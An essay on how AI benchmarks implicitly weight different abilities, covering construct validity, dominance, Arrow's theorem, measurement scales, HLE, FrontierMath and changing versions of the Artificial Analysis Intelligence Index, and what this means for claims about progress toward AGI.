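# Choosing and justifying what AI benchmarks measure as progress toward general intelligence

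## What does it mean for a benchmark to measure a dimension of capability?

An AI benchmark is a standard test for artificial intelligence systems. It consists of a set of tasks, a rule for grading the answers and, usually, a way of combining the grades into one overall score. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), a paper on ranking systems across many tests, lists much the same parts. Some benchmarks hold a single kind of task, such as naming what a photograph shows. Others are broad, such as the widely used MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to world history. Researchers give the same tasks to many systems, compare the scores and plot them against time. People read the rising line as progress in AI, and often as progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with roughly the breadth and level of human cognitive ability, though definitions of the term differ.

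That reading assumes that capability varies along a single scale. But AI systems have many abilities, and a system can improve in one while it stays the same or gets worse in another. A single score can only be higher or lower, so whoever builds it has to decide, knowingly or not, how much each ability counts.

### Target and score

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. Its example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is whether each answer exactly matches the correct one. The phenomenon is the benchmark's target, the quantity its makers want to measure, while the score is the result of the test. A system that solves 90 percent of the problems scores 90, but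 that alone does not show how well it reasons.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers applied it to traits, such as personality, that they couldn't observe directly. Testers can check whether the tasks cover all the important parts of the ability, whether scores predict performance outside the test, and whether scores agree with other tests of the same ability but not with tests of something else. Mundane design choices can weaken validity. AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so Bean and colleagues warn that success on it would not predict success with larger numbers. About a fifth of the benchmarks they reviewed require a specific output format, so a system can lose marks for formatting.

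Their review covered 445 language model benchmarks. Of these, 78.2 percent included a definition of what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The target of 61.2 percent of the benchmarks was a composite ability, meaning one made up of other abilities. Good tests of the parts are not enough to measure such an ability. Someone with excellent tests of mathematics and planning could still have no idea how much each should count toward "general capability".

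### Capability space and dominance

A capability space is an imagined space with one axis for each ability, in which every AI system is a point. A space with two abilities can be drawn on graph paper, and the same arithmetic applies to one with forty, even though nobody can draw it.

Hypothetical system A scores 80 in mathematics and 20 on long tasks, which take many steps. Hypothetical system B scores 50 in mathematics and 60 on long tasks. Which is more capable?

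For some pairs of systems, this kind of question has an answer beyond reasonable dispute. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every ability and strictly better on at least one. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) gives the formal definition for two measures, accuracy and efficiency, and it extends to any number of them. A system C with 85 in mathematics and 65 on long tasks dominates both A and B, so it ranks above them however important one considers mathematics.

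*Organizing Intelligence* (2026), which models firms that employ both people and AI, uses dominance to define superintelligence. An AI qualifies if it dominates the convex hull of human capabilities, which is roughly every human profile of abilities and every blend of such profiles. The definition needs no weights, but an AI that outdid everyone at everything except one minor skill would fail it. Each added ability is also another chance for a reversal, so dominance tends to settle fewer comparisons as the list of abilities grows.

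Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A is better at mathematics and B is better at long tasks. Ranking them requires weights, which are numbers that set how much each ability counts. If the weight on mathematics is *w* and the weight on long tasks is 1 − *w*, A's combined score is 80*w* + 20(1 − *w*) and B's is 50*w* + 60(1 − *w*).

| Weight on mathematics | A's score | B's score | Leader |
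|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 38 | 57 | B |
| 0.5 | 50 | 55 | B |
| 4/7 (about 0.57) | 54.3 | 54.3 | tie |
| 0.7 | 62 | 53 | A |

Both systems are the same in every row. A leads by 30 points in mathematics and B leads by 40 points on long tasks, and the weights determine how much each lead counts relative to the other. The two leads count equally when mathematics has a weight of 4/7.

Each choice of weights defines a direction through capability space, and a system's combined score is its position along that direction. Here, a "dimension" of capability means such a direction, used to rank or measure systems. Mathematics alone is a dimension, with all the weight on one axis. A weighting of 70 percent mathematics and 30 percent long tasks is another. A system that gains 3 points in mathematics and loses 7 on long tasks keeps the same score on the second dimension, because the weighted changes cancel.

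### Weights that nobody chose

Many benchmarks don't state any weights. As *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) notes, benchmarks usually treat all test items as equally relevant and take a plain sum or average. This gives every item the same weight, which puts B ahead in the table. The weight of each kind of task then depends on how many items of that kind the makers happened to write. If a benchmark has 70 mathematics questions and 30 long tasks, the fraction of items solved gives mathematics a weight of 0.7, even if nobody discussed that choice. The paper instead starts from a target preference between pairs of models, learns a weight for each question so that the benchmark's ranking fits that preference, and then tests whether the weights carry over to models outside the training data. That preference sets the direction, so a reader can at least ask whose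 preference it is.

How much this matters in practice depends on how often real systems resemble A and B. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models from many benchmarks on one scale by assuming that a single number describes each model's capability. The paper acknowledges that one model may be better at coding and another at multimodal understanding, which involves images as well as text, but reports that the single number predicts benchmark scores well overall. If abilities mostly rise together, then in many pairs of systems one will be at least as good as the other on nearly every ability, and most sensible weights will put them in the same order.

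Sometimes, though, a conclusion depends on the choice of index, a single score computed from several benchmarks. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capability, relied mainly on one index, then repeated its analysis on a second index and on a scale based on people's votes between pairs of models. Two findings kept the same direction on both of these other scales. A third held on the voting scale but not on the second index.

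Voting could replace weights, but it can fail to produce a ranking. Each test would cast a vote on each pair of systems, and the system with more votes would rank higher. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) tried this on published results for MMLU, using accuracy, response time and answer length. (The last two measure efficiency more than ability, and the models are old, but the same problem can arise with tests of ability and newer models.) On the formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on time and length. Each model lost to one of the others, so no ranking fits all three majority votes. When the researchers searched across combinations of accuracy and efficiency measures, they found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

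Averaging each model's rank across the measures eliminates circular rankings, but the order of two models can then depend on which other models are included. On the world history questions, Claude-3-Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 among 15 models. When the researchers added a sixteenth, Llama-2, which was less accurate than all the others, Claude-3-Opus dropped below GPT-3.5, though neither had changed. Similar reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

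Both results rest on a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. Suppose there are at least three candidates and at least two voters, and a rule has to turn any possible set of individual rankings into one coherent ranking. Arrow showed that no such rule can respect unanimous preferences, avoid making one voter a dictator, and also let the order of any two candidates depend only on how voters rank those two. Gordienko and colleagues stress that real tests do not produce every possible set of rankings. Majority voting works, for example, if the models can be placed along a line so that each measure's ranking peaks at one point and falls with distance on either side. On MMLU this held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 settings they tried. Whether voting works depends on the particular models and measures, so it has to be checked for each case. Giving each measure one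 vote is also a decision to treat all measures as equally important.

### Choosing a direction for a purpose

Lizka Vaintrob (2026) argues in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* that we can talk meaningfully about AI progress even if no ranking of systems is correct in itself. The piece is an informal forum essay, and she disclaims any real background in benchmarking. "There's no canonical 'capability dimension'", she writes. Different systems find different tasks hard, and there may be no true way to rank a mind with superb logic and a bad memory against one with a superb memory and bad logic. But "we can often reasonably pick a specific dimension of capability to focus on", depending on what we want to know. Someone who wants to know how soon AI will write most software can look at coding ability. Someone who asks whether AGI is arriving faster than before probably wants to know about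 progress along the expected route to it. She complains that for many AGI benchmarks, nobody has committed to any such choice.

The reply seems right when there is a specific purpose. A company that needs long tasks done has good reason to weight them heavily and prefer B, and another company's different weights do not make that preference wrong. But the reply cannot establish a direction for "general capability" when no purpose is specified.

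The expected route to AGI may also bend, whereas a dimension has the same weights everywhere in capability space. A path is an ordered route through that space, straight or bent, from present systems to a stated end such as general AI. Suppose someone expects AI to improve first in mathematics alone, from 50 to 80, while long tasks stay at 20, and then on long tasks alone, from 20 to 80. Only mathematics counts as progress on the first stretch, and only long tasks count on the second. System A, with 80 in mathematics and 20 on long tasks, is at the bend. System B, with 50 and 60, is off the path, so measuring its progress along the path requires a further rule.

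Economists already use paths in this sense. *Organizing Intelligence* models AI's profile of abilities as moving along a smooth curve, with one number giving its position, to study how wages and the structure of industry change as AI improves. Economists can assume the curve in a model, but a benchmark maker who wants to measure real systems against a path needs reason to believe that AI will follow it.

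### Direction and spacing

Vaintrob describes a benchmark as a distorted projection of capability. The score tracks some underlying dimension but stretches some parts of it and compresses others, so a small gain in ability may raise the score a lot and a large gain may barely change it. The distortion depends on which tasks the makers sampled and how those tasks cluster. Her example is FrontierMath, which had 300 difficult mathematics problems in the version she discussed. A rise of 20 percentage points there means 60 more problems solved. The system may have become much better at mathematics in general, or it may have learned one trick that solves 60 similar problems. The score is the same in both cases, so someone has to look at which problems the system solved to tell them apart.

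Which direction a score follows is a separate question from whether equal steps in the score are equal steps along that direction. Vaintrob also separates the two. She suggests that if a score falls while the ability people care about rises, it may be better described as a projection of some other dimension than as a warped view of the intended one. A good thermometer has evenly spaced marks but doesn't measure humidity. If we want to measure temperature, a list of rooms from coldest to warmest tracks the right quantity but doesn't show how large the gaps are.

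The psychologist S. S. Stevens gave the standard vocabulary for the spacing question. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) sorts scales by which changes to their numbers preserve the information they record. The list of rooms is an ordinal scale, which records only order, so any relabelling that keeps the order preserves all of its information.

On an interval scale, equal differences represent equal amounts. In Celsius, for example, going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase in temperature as going from 20 to 30. But the zero point is a convention, so ratios of Celsius temperatures are not meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30.

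A ratio scale adds a true zero. The Kelvin scale, for example, starts at absolute zero. Objects at 60°C and 30°C are at about 333 and 303 kelvins, so the first is only about a tenth hotter. Claiming that AI progress has sped up requires at least an interval scale of capability, and claiming that a system is "twice as capable" requires a ratio scale.

The two questions are connected again when somebody adds scores for different abilities together. Suppose the mathematics scores of A and B, 80 and 50, are only ordinal. Then replacing them with 90 and 40 keeps all the information they record, namely that A is better, but it can change which system has the higher weighted average. With equal weights, B leads by 55 to 50 on the original scores, and A leads by 55 to 50 on the new ones. Dominance depends only on the order on each axis, so system C stays on top under any relabelling that preserves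 that order.

Stevens, himself a psychologist, classed most of the scales used in his field as ordinal and said that, strictly speaking, nobody should average scores on them. He did not want to forbid averaging, though, because it often led to useful results. He described intelligence tests as using ordinal scales meant to approximate interval scales.

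## How do benchmark makers decide what to measure now?

Even benchmark makers who never discuss weights need rules for which tasks to include. Those rules determine how many tasks of each kind there are, and therefore how much each ability counts toward the score. Even a rule that sounds purely practical, such as using only questions that a computer can grade, gives zero weight to any ability it excludes. Most large benchmarks combine several such rules.

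### Difficulty for human experts

FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark in Vaintrob's example, comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that builds benchmarks and tracks AI progress. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch sorts the problems into tiers by how much training a person would need to solve them. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. The current version has 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4, so a plain average over all of them would give research-level problems about 13 percent of the weight.

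This rule counts abilities that take people years to acquire and excludes those that nearly every adult has, because experts don't find them hard. But different tasks are hard for people and for AI systems. The forum post *a four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index with human* notes that most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite.

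How hard experts find a problem is also an unreliable guide to how long AI will take to solve it. Epoch said in its description of Tier 4, quoted in *AI co-mathematician* (2026), that some problems might remain "unsolved by AI for decades". By May 2026, the system described in that paper had solved 23 of the 48 problems Epoch gave it, with no limit on how many times it could call a model.

Problems this hard are also difficult to check. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of its benchmark that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems.

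Tests of this kind are also expensive, so whoever pays has a say in which abilities get one. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, for example. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) criticise OpenAI and Epoch for keeping the funding secret until OpenAI released its o3 model and advertised the model's FrontierMath score.

### Failure by current models

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 public questions in more than a hundred subjects, including classical ballet, chess and immunology. One question is how many paired tendons a particular small bone supports in hummingbirds. Phan, Gatti and colleagues collected the questions from nearly 1,000 experts, with a prize pool of $500,000 (*Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025).

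Before an expert submitted a question, an automatic check tested it on four leading models of the time: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. It also tested questions without an image on o1-mini and o1-preview. A question with one exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. For multiple-choice questions, the paper gives two versions of the rule. The main text says the models had to do worse on average than random guessing, while the appendix says at most one of them could answer correctly. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed, and human reviewers then chose among those.

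A screen like this gives the most weight to the tasks the screening models do worst on. For example, suppose systems A and B from the previous section are tested on a pool of 100 mathematics questions and 100 long tasks. A solves 80 of the mathematics questions and 20 of the long tasks. If the makers discard everything A can solve, 20 mathematics questions and 80 long tasks remain, so mathematics has a weight of 0.2 in a plain average. If they screen the same pool against B instead, with the same intentions, 50 mathematics questions and 40 long tasks remain, and mathematics has a weight of about 0.56.

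The choice of screening model can also bias the ranking. *FrontierScience* (2026), a set of expert-level science tasks, discarded some tasks that OpenAI's internal models solved, and its makers expect this to bias the results against those models. Phan and colleagues used several models from three companies, which should reduce this problem, but the screening still reduced the weight of abilities that all of those models already had. They acknowledge that the low scores at release, such as 2.7 percent for GPT-4o and 8.0 percent for o1, were "partially by design".

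A model can also fail a question because the official answer is wrong, so a screen of this kind tends to let faulty questions through. HLE's human review could catch only some of them, since reviewers did not have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. After several rounds of auditing and repair, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4 percent of the answers in the public set. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely examined physics questions had official answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. A model that answers such a question correctly loses marks. Phan and colleagues point out that not every disputed answer is wrong, because in several cases one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter.

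### What a computer can grade

HLE bans open-ended questions and questions that depend on subjective interpretation. About a quarter of its questions are multiple-choice, and the rest require a short answer, which an AI model compares with the official one. Exact matching of this sort is by far the most common scoring method. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81.3 percent of benchmarks used it for at least part of the score, and only 13.0 percent used human ratings.

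Benchmark makers favor questions that a computer can mark, mostly because of cost. A computer can mark thousands of answers overnight, and nobody has to argue about the marks. As a result, benchmarks give too much weight to work that ends in a number, a name or a piece of code that either runs or doesn't. They give little or no weight to explaining a result clearly, choosing a good research question or judging whether an argument is worth pursuing, although each matters a great deal in the professions these tests draw on.

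This can exclude a lot even within one subject, such as mathematics. Mathematicians mainly produce proofs, but a benchmark graded on final answers ignores the quality of the proof. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues that it is unclear how far even hard benchmarks of this kind test mathematical reasoning, since a model may reach the answer by memory, pattern-matching or a shortcut. Designers do try to make answers hard to guess. *About FrontierMath* explains that even Epoch AI's collection of unsolved research problems includes only those whose solutions a computer can verify, so that people don't need to read AI-written proofs each time.

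### Headroom and popularity

If every leading system scores 98 percent on a test, the test can't show which is better. The post *a benchmark is a sensor* argues that a benchmark measures a model's capability precisely within some range and poorly outside it. Benchmark makers therefore want headroom, meaning a gap between current scores and the maximum.

*EuroExec* (2026), a test of business decisions that European executives face, has an explicit rule for excluding questions that a model already answers well. One model answered each candidate question five times, and a second marked the answers against a checklist. The makers kept the question only if the answers met, on average, at most 60 percent of the checklist. This rule is less strict than HLE's screen because it allows questions on which a model partly succeeds.

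Benchmarks need headroom, meaning room for scores to rise, to tell the best systems apart. But requiring headroom excludes abilities that AI has mastered, however important they are, so the score would not change if a new model became worse at one of them. What counts as progress also changes whenever makers replace an old test with a harder one, which happens often. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, cites a finding that nearly half of sixty benchmarks were already saturated, meaning they had no headroom left, and that older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated.

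Epoch AI began its benchmark collection with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MATH Level 5, because both were convenient to run, not yet saturated and in frequent use. As MATH Level 5 neared saturation, Epoch added a harder set of competition problems. It also added FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix problems in real software. Epoch had a sensible reason for each addition, but three of the five benchmarks test mathematics, so a plain average would have given mathematics a weight of 60 percent.

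Epoch AI has since built the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one number using a statistical method rather than a plain average. Epoch says the benchmarks it includes should be "diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated, and widely used". Few index makers explain their choices this fully. These criteria conflict, because a benchmark takes time to become widely used and may saturate in the meantime, and Epoch doesn't say how it weighs them against each other. Requiring wide use also favours tests that many developers already run, so new or expensive tests of unusual abilities are likely to be added late. The index leaves out ratings based on head-to-head comparisons because it needs scores between 0 and 1. It also needs at least four benchmark results for each model, and Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may score low even if it is very capable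 in its own field.

Epoch's selection of benchmarks keeps changing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Epoch began tracking nine more benchmarks in June and then another 13, seven of which feed into the index. At the index's launch, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* described a plan to let users pick their own subset of benchmarks "in case you disagree with our choices". This would let them test whether a conclusion depends on the selection.

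The availability of scores can determine how much weight an ability gets, even if no one has judged how important the ability is. Before looking at any results, Zhu decided to study only benchmarks with scores for at least sixty models. One benchmark of AI agents had too few. The only benchmark that combined images with text had enough, but requiring it would have cut the number of models with complete results from 96 to at most 66, so Zhu moved it to a side analysis. This was a reasonable statistical decision, but it gave image understanding a weight of zero in the main results.

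Benchmark makers who choose tests because they are popular also inherit those tests' gaps. Branford and Kraft describe an analysis of 20 question-answering datasets, several of which had too many questions about men and Western places. Elite Western institutions had created most of the popular datasets. Averaging scores hides a model's weakness on a thinly covered topic, because the few questions on that topic barely affect the average.

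### A review of 445 benchmarks

These cases might be unusual, but Bean and colleagues surveyed benchmarks more broadly. They started with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, and an AI model then screened out papers that did not introduce a benchmark of language-model ability. Twenty-nine experts examined the remaining 522 and kept 445. For each paper, they recorded what the benchmark was supposed to measure, where its tasks came from, how it scored answers and what evidence its makers offered.

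About 59 percent of the benchmarks either lacked a definition or used a contested one, according to the paper's main figures. The share is about 55 percent by the counts in its appendix, which come from a slightly different question. Convenience also shaped the tasks, with 12.3 percent of the benchmarks taking all of their items from readily available datasets and another 27.0 percent taking some. Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks.

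About half of the benchmarks (53.4 percent) offered any evidence of construct validity, and the standard was low, since the makers' argument that their design better captured users' intentions could count as evidence. Only 16.0 percent gave uncertainty estimates or used statistical tests to compare models. Without validity evidence or statistics, a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead is more than chance or whether it reflects the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

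Experts had to use judgement to make these classifications. When a second reviewer read 46 of the papers, the agreement score was 0.52, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so small differences between the percentages mean little. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and HLE appeared too late to be included. About 80 percent of the benchmarks reported separate scores for parts of the test, so readers who dislike the implied weights can often apply their own.

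### Starting from a question

The opposite practice is to start with a question and then look for a test. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (August 2026) lists questions about AI and the evidence that might help answer each one.

| Question | Tests or evidence |
|---|---|
| Can AI do whole jobs, beyond narrow tasks? | MirrorCode (rebuilding large programs), Remote Labor Index (real freelance projects), a café that an AI agent runs |
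| Is AI improving where it could soon have a large economic effect? | Tests of cybersecurity and computer use; perhaps guiding factory repairs |
| Is the gap between leading and trailing models the same in every field? | No particular benchmark yet |
| Why do benchmark scores rise together? | The Epoch Capabilities Index |
| Can AI do AI research? | A broad set of tests, still to be built |
| Can AI learn on the fly? | EBR-bench (repeated play of a long board game) |
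| How much does extra thinking time help? | Experiments, which tend to show diminishing gains |
| Does training by trial and reward carry over to unfamiliar tasks? | Puzzles from an undisclosed game; MirrorCode in less common programming languages |
| Can AI come up with new ideas? | FrontierMath: Open Problems |

Starting from a question can change what benchmark makers measure. EBR-bench is meant to test whether models learn, so what matters is how much better they play after several games. By August, models played reasonably well from the start but improved little, if at all, with repetition, which the level of play alone would not have shown.

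A question rarely determines every weight, though. The answer to "Can AI do my job?" depends on the job, and a programming test is weak evidence about nursing. The older rules also apply at the next step, since the problems meant to reveal new ideas must still have solutions that a computer can check. And Epoch does not always start with the question. Its fourth question is how to interpret the single dimension behind its index, which it had already built and published.

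### The defence of narrow tests

Benchmark makers can fairly reply to much of this that a useful test need not measure general intelligence and can serve a narrower purpose, as FrontierMath does for mathematics. Phan and colleagues say that a high score on HLE "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities" or AGI, because the exam tests structured academic problems and leaves out open-ended research. Bean and colleagues' data give this reply some support, since their experts judged that the claims in nearly all the papers (435 against 18) stayed within the definition the makers were using.

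The defence is convincing if the claim is narrow. But Phan and colleagues also offer HLE to scientists and policymakers as "a clear measure of AI progress", and the contact address on their paper begins with "agibenchmark". Hard questions with easily checked answers aren't enough to justify that broader use. The makers would also need to explain why the measure should consist entirely of closed-ended academic questions and exclude open-ended research. Bean and colleagues make a similar distinction for GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They consider it generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics, but ask for a clearer argument when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning.

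## What goes wrong when the dimension is left unstated?

Vaintrob's brief complaint about AGI benchmarks amounts to the following argument. People disagree about what general capability is, and the makers of AGI benchmarks don't say which version they are tracking. The score therefore depends on which abilities the mix of tasks happens to favour. A different and equally defensible mix could have supported a different conclusion, so a claim based on the score that progress is speeding up, slowing down or halfway to AGI has no fixed meaning. Vaintrob attributes most of the trouble with trend lines to uneven spacing, but this argument would hold even if every score were perfectly spaced.

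### People mean different things by AGI

*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) collects differing definitions of AGI from the companies that build the leading models. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Google DeepMind's definition requires AI to be at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and Microsoft's AI chief describes a common view that AI must match people at all tasks. According to leaked documents that Fletcher and Khan cite, Microsoft and OpenAI also had a definition that required $100 billion in profits. Academic definitions tend to stress learning and adaptation. An AI that got much better at processing invoices would come closer to AGI on OpenAI's definition, but hardly at all on a definition based on learning unfamiliar skills.

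Most of these definitions compare AI with humans without saying which humans. Fletcher and Khan point out that the comparison could be with the best person at each task, a random person or an average over everyone.

In a 2023 essay on the word "consciousness", AI researcher Andrew Critch suggested one reason why such disagreements last. People can form what he called a conflationary alliance, in which they support the same word while meaning different things by it. When he asked people what they meant by consciousness, some described awareness of their own thoughts and others pleasure and pain. They could all agree that consciousness was valuable as long as nobody asked for a definition. Settling on one definition would break up the alliance, so its members have a reason to keep the word vague.

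Vaintrob suspects that something similar happens with "general capability". An investor may care about which jobs AI can do, while a safety researcher may care about whether it can act without supervision. Both can welcome a benchmark of "progress toward AGI", but a benchmark maker who chose one meaning might lose one of these audiences. This is a guess about motives that neither she nor Critch tested on benchmark makers. Fletcher and Khan describe a related incentive in the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, where a declaration of AGI had financial consequences. They think such a threshold may reward delay and ambiguity. The ambiguity may also be unintentional, because, as Vaintrob mentions, many benchmark makers may not have worked out what they want to measure.

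Disagreement about a word doesn't always change a result, though. For example, everyone in these disputes should agree that a system that is better at everything is more capable. The first step shows that someone has to choose a direction, but not that the choice affects the result.

### Stated weights without a stated target

The second step does not hold for every benchmark. Phan and colleagues say that a high score on Humanity's Last Exam would not by itself show AGI. François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. Some index makers publish every weight they use.

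Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks AI models, publishes a table of the weights in its Intelligence Index, so anyone can work out the index's direction. Version 5, released in October 2026, combines nine tests and gives a quarter of the weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and a "general" category.

It is less clear why that direction is the right one. Artificial Analysis describes the index on its methodology page as a "helpful synthesis of overall language model intelligence", but its announcement of version 5 describes a different target, tasks "reflecting real-world usage today". An index of usage should weight each kind of work by how often people ask AI to do it, and those weights are unlikely to be four equal quarters. If the index is meant to measure overall intelligence, the company needs a reason to leave out speech and languages other than English,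 which it tests separately.

So the second step still holds, but more narrowly. Index makers can state their weights exactly without stating a target that others could use to judge whether the weights are wrong.

### One index, five mixes of tests

If an index's target doesn't determine its tests' weights, the weights can change for other reasons. For example, the detailed version history of the Artificial Analysis index lists five releases in 2026 that changed which tests counted.

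| Version (2026) | Main tests added | Main tests dropped | Agents / coding / science / general (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, January | GDPval-AA (office work), AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge), CritPt (physics) | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench (programming), AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 |
| 4.1, June | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work), τ³-Banking (customer service) | Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom, IFBench (following instructions) | 34 / 24 / 24 / 18 |
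| 4.2, September | AA-Briefcase (long business projects), GDP.pdf (professional documents) | GPQA Diamond | 30 / 20 / 20 / 30 |
| 4.3, September | Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA (business software) | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | 30 / 20 / 20 / 30 |
| 5.0, October | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond | GDPval-AA, SciCode (scientific programming), AA-LCR (long documents), Humanity's Last Exam | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 |

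The category weights were the same in October as in January, but none of the ten tests in January's version remained in the same form. The "agents" category had also become "knowledge work". The index lost its only test devoted to mathematics when AIME was removed in January, so improving in mathematics alone would have raised a model's score less from then on.

The most visible effect was on the level of the scores. Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Opus 5 led version 4.1.1 in August with a score of 63. A month later, the same model scored 51 on version 4.3, although it had not become worse at anything. Artificial Analysis rescores models for each new version, so comparisons within a version are still fair, but a chart joining the two scores would show a steep drop.

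Rankings changed too, at least among models with close scores. On version 3.0, Gemini 3 Pro scored 73 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70, according to the news site Aigazine. On version 4.0, Opus 4.5 led by 49 to 48, according to The Decoder, another news site. A one-point lead may mean little, but Opus 4.5 was no longer three points behind. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra on version 4.2, and days later the two tied at 53 on version 4.3.

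The measured size of an improvement also depended on the version. GPT-6 Astra led its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by 4 points on version 4.2 and by 6 points on version 4.3, released a few days later. Between the two versions, Artificial Analysis replaced tests that carried 15 percent of the weight. Astra beat Sol by about 19 points on the new Terminal-Bench (10 percent of the weight) and by about 9 on AutomationBench-AA (5 percent), and these two tests supply about 2.3 of the 6 points. Rounding and some small technical changes may account for part of the increase from 4 to 6 points.

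A bigger shift came in October, when Artificial Analysis reported that the gap between the overall leader and the best open model, one that anyone can download and run, had grown from 3 points to 12. The 12-point figure counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open, although its maker had only promised to release it for download. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, puts the best models already available for download 26 points behind the leader. The article attributes the wider gap partly to a change in which questions are secret. Private test sets or hidden answers now make up 60 percent of the index. If open models did well on earlier versions because public questions had leaked into their training, version 5 may be a more accurate measure of the same thing.

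That can't fully explain the 12-point gap. On HLE-Diamond, whose questions are public, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37 percent, against 68 percent for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. The test has a weight of 10 percent, so it accounts for 3.1 of the 12 points. But Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so someone who cared mainly about command-line work could reasonably put it first.

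Still, Anthropic and OpenAI stayed at the top of the index in September and October despite all the changes. August's minor update, which mostly changed the AI models that grade answers, moved most scores by less than a point, although one model gained 2.7 points. The third step of the argument therefore holds best for close comparisons and the size of gaps, and doesn't show that the whole ranking is arbitrary.

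Artificial Analysis changed its index because it wanted harder, more realistic tasks and wanted to stop developers from gaming the tests. It dropped GPQA Diamond, which it called "exceptional", because models had saturated it. These are good reasons if the index is meant to help people choose a model today, but each change makes the index worse at measuring progress over several years. In June, Artificial Analysis still said the index served both purposes. In October it launched a separate Progress Index, which uses a statistical model to place models from different periods on one continuous scale. Separating the two purposes is sensible, and the new index can handle tests being added and removed, but someone still has to decide which abilities to test.

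### Speed and distance

Trends are more sensitive to the choice of weights than rankings are. Suppose a company releases three models, a year apart, that score (20, 20), (50, 25) and (60, 60) on mathematics and long tasks. Each model beats the previous one on both measures, so their ranking is the same whatever the weights.

| Weight on mathematics | First model | Second model | Third model | Yearly gains |
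|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 47.5 | 60 | 27.5, then 12.5 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 20, then 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 27.5 | 60 | 7.5, then 32.5 |

Progress slows by more than half if most of the weight is on mathematics, but becomes more than four times as fast if most of it is on long tasks. If *w* is the weight on mathematics, the first gain is 5 + 25*w* and the second is 35 − 25*w*, which are equal when *w* is 0.6. Even a mild disagreement about the weight matters near that point, because progress speeds up when *w* is 0.5 and slows down when it is 0.7.

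This affects any claim that AI progress has accelerated, including the dispute over whether it did so in 2024. The claim that a particular index's score rose by more this year than last can be definite, but it becomes unclear when people drop the name of the index and say that AI itself is progressing faster. They could avoid this by checking whether the claim holds across a range of weights. If everyone agreed that mathematics should have a weight between 0.7 and 0.9 in the example, they could agree that progress had slowed without settling on an exact number.

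Claims about how far a model is from AGI have the same problem. If AGI means 100 on both abilities, the second model is 47.5 percent of the way there with the first set of weights and 27.5 percent with the last, though the model itself is the same. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, mentions an estimate that AI had achieved 88 percent of the capabilities needed for AGI, and says such figures have little justification. A percentage needs an agreed endpoint as well as weights, and the definitions above have different endpoints.

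### Would a bigger benchmark help?

Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Emily Bender and colleagues argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) that trying to include everything would not fix a benchmark's partial mix of tasks. The title comes from a Sesame Street picture book in which Grover visits a museum supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. He walks through rooms of oddly sorted objects until he reaches a door marked "everything else", which leads outside.

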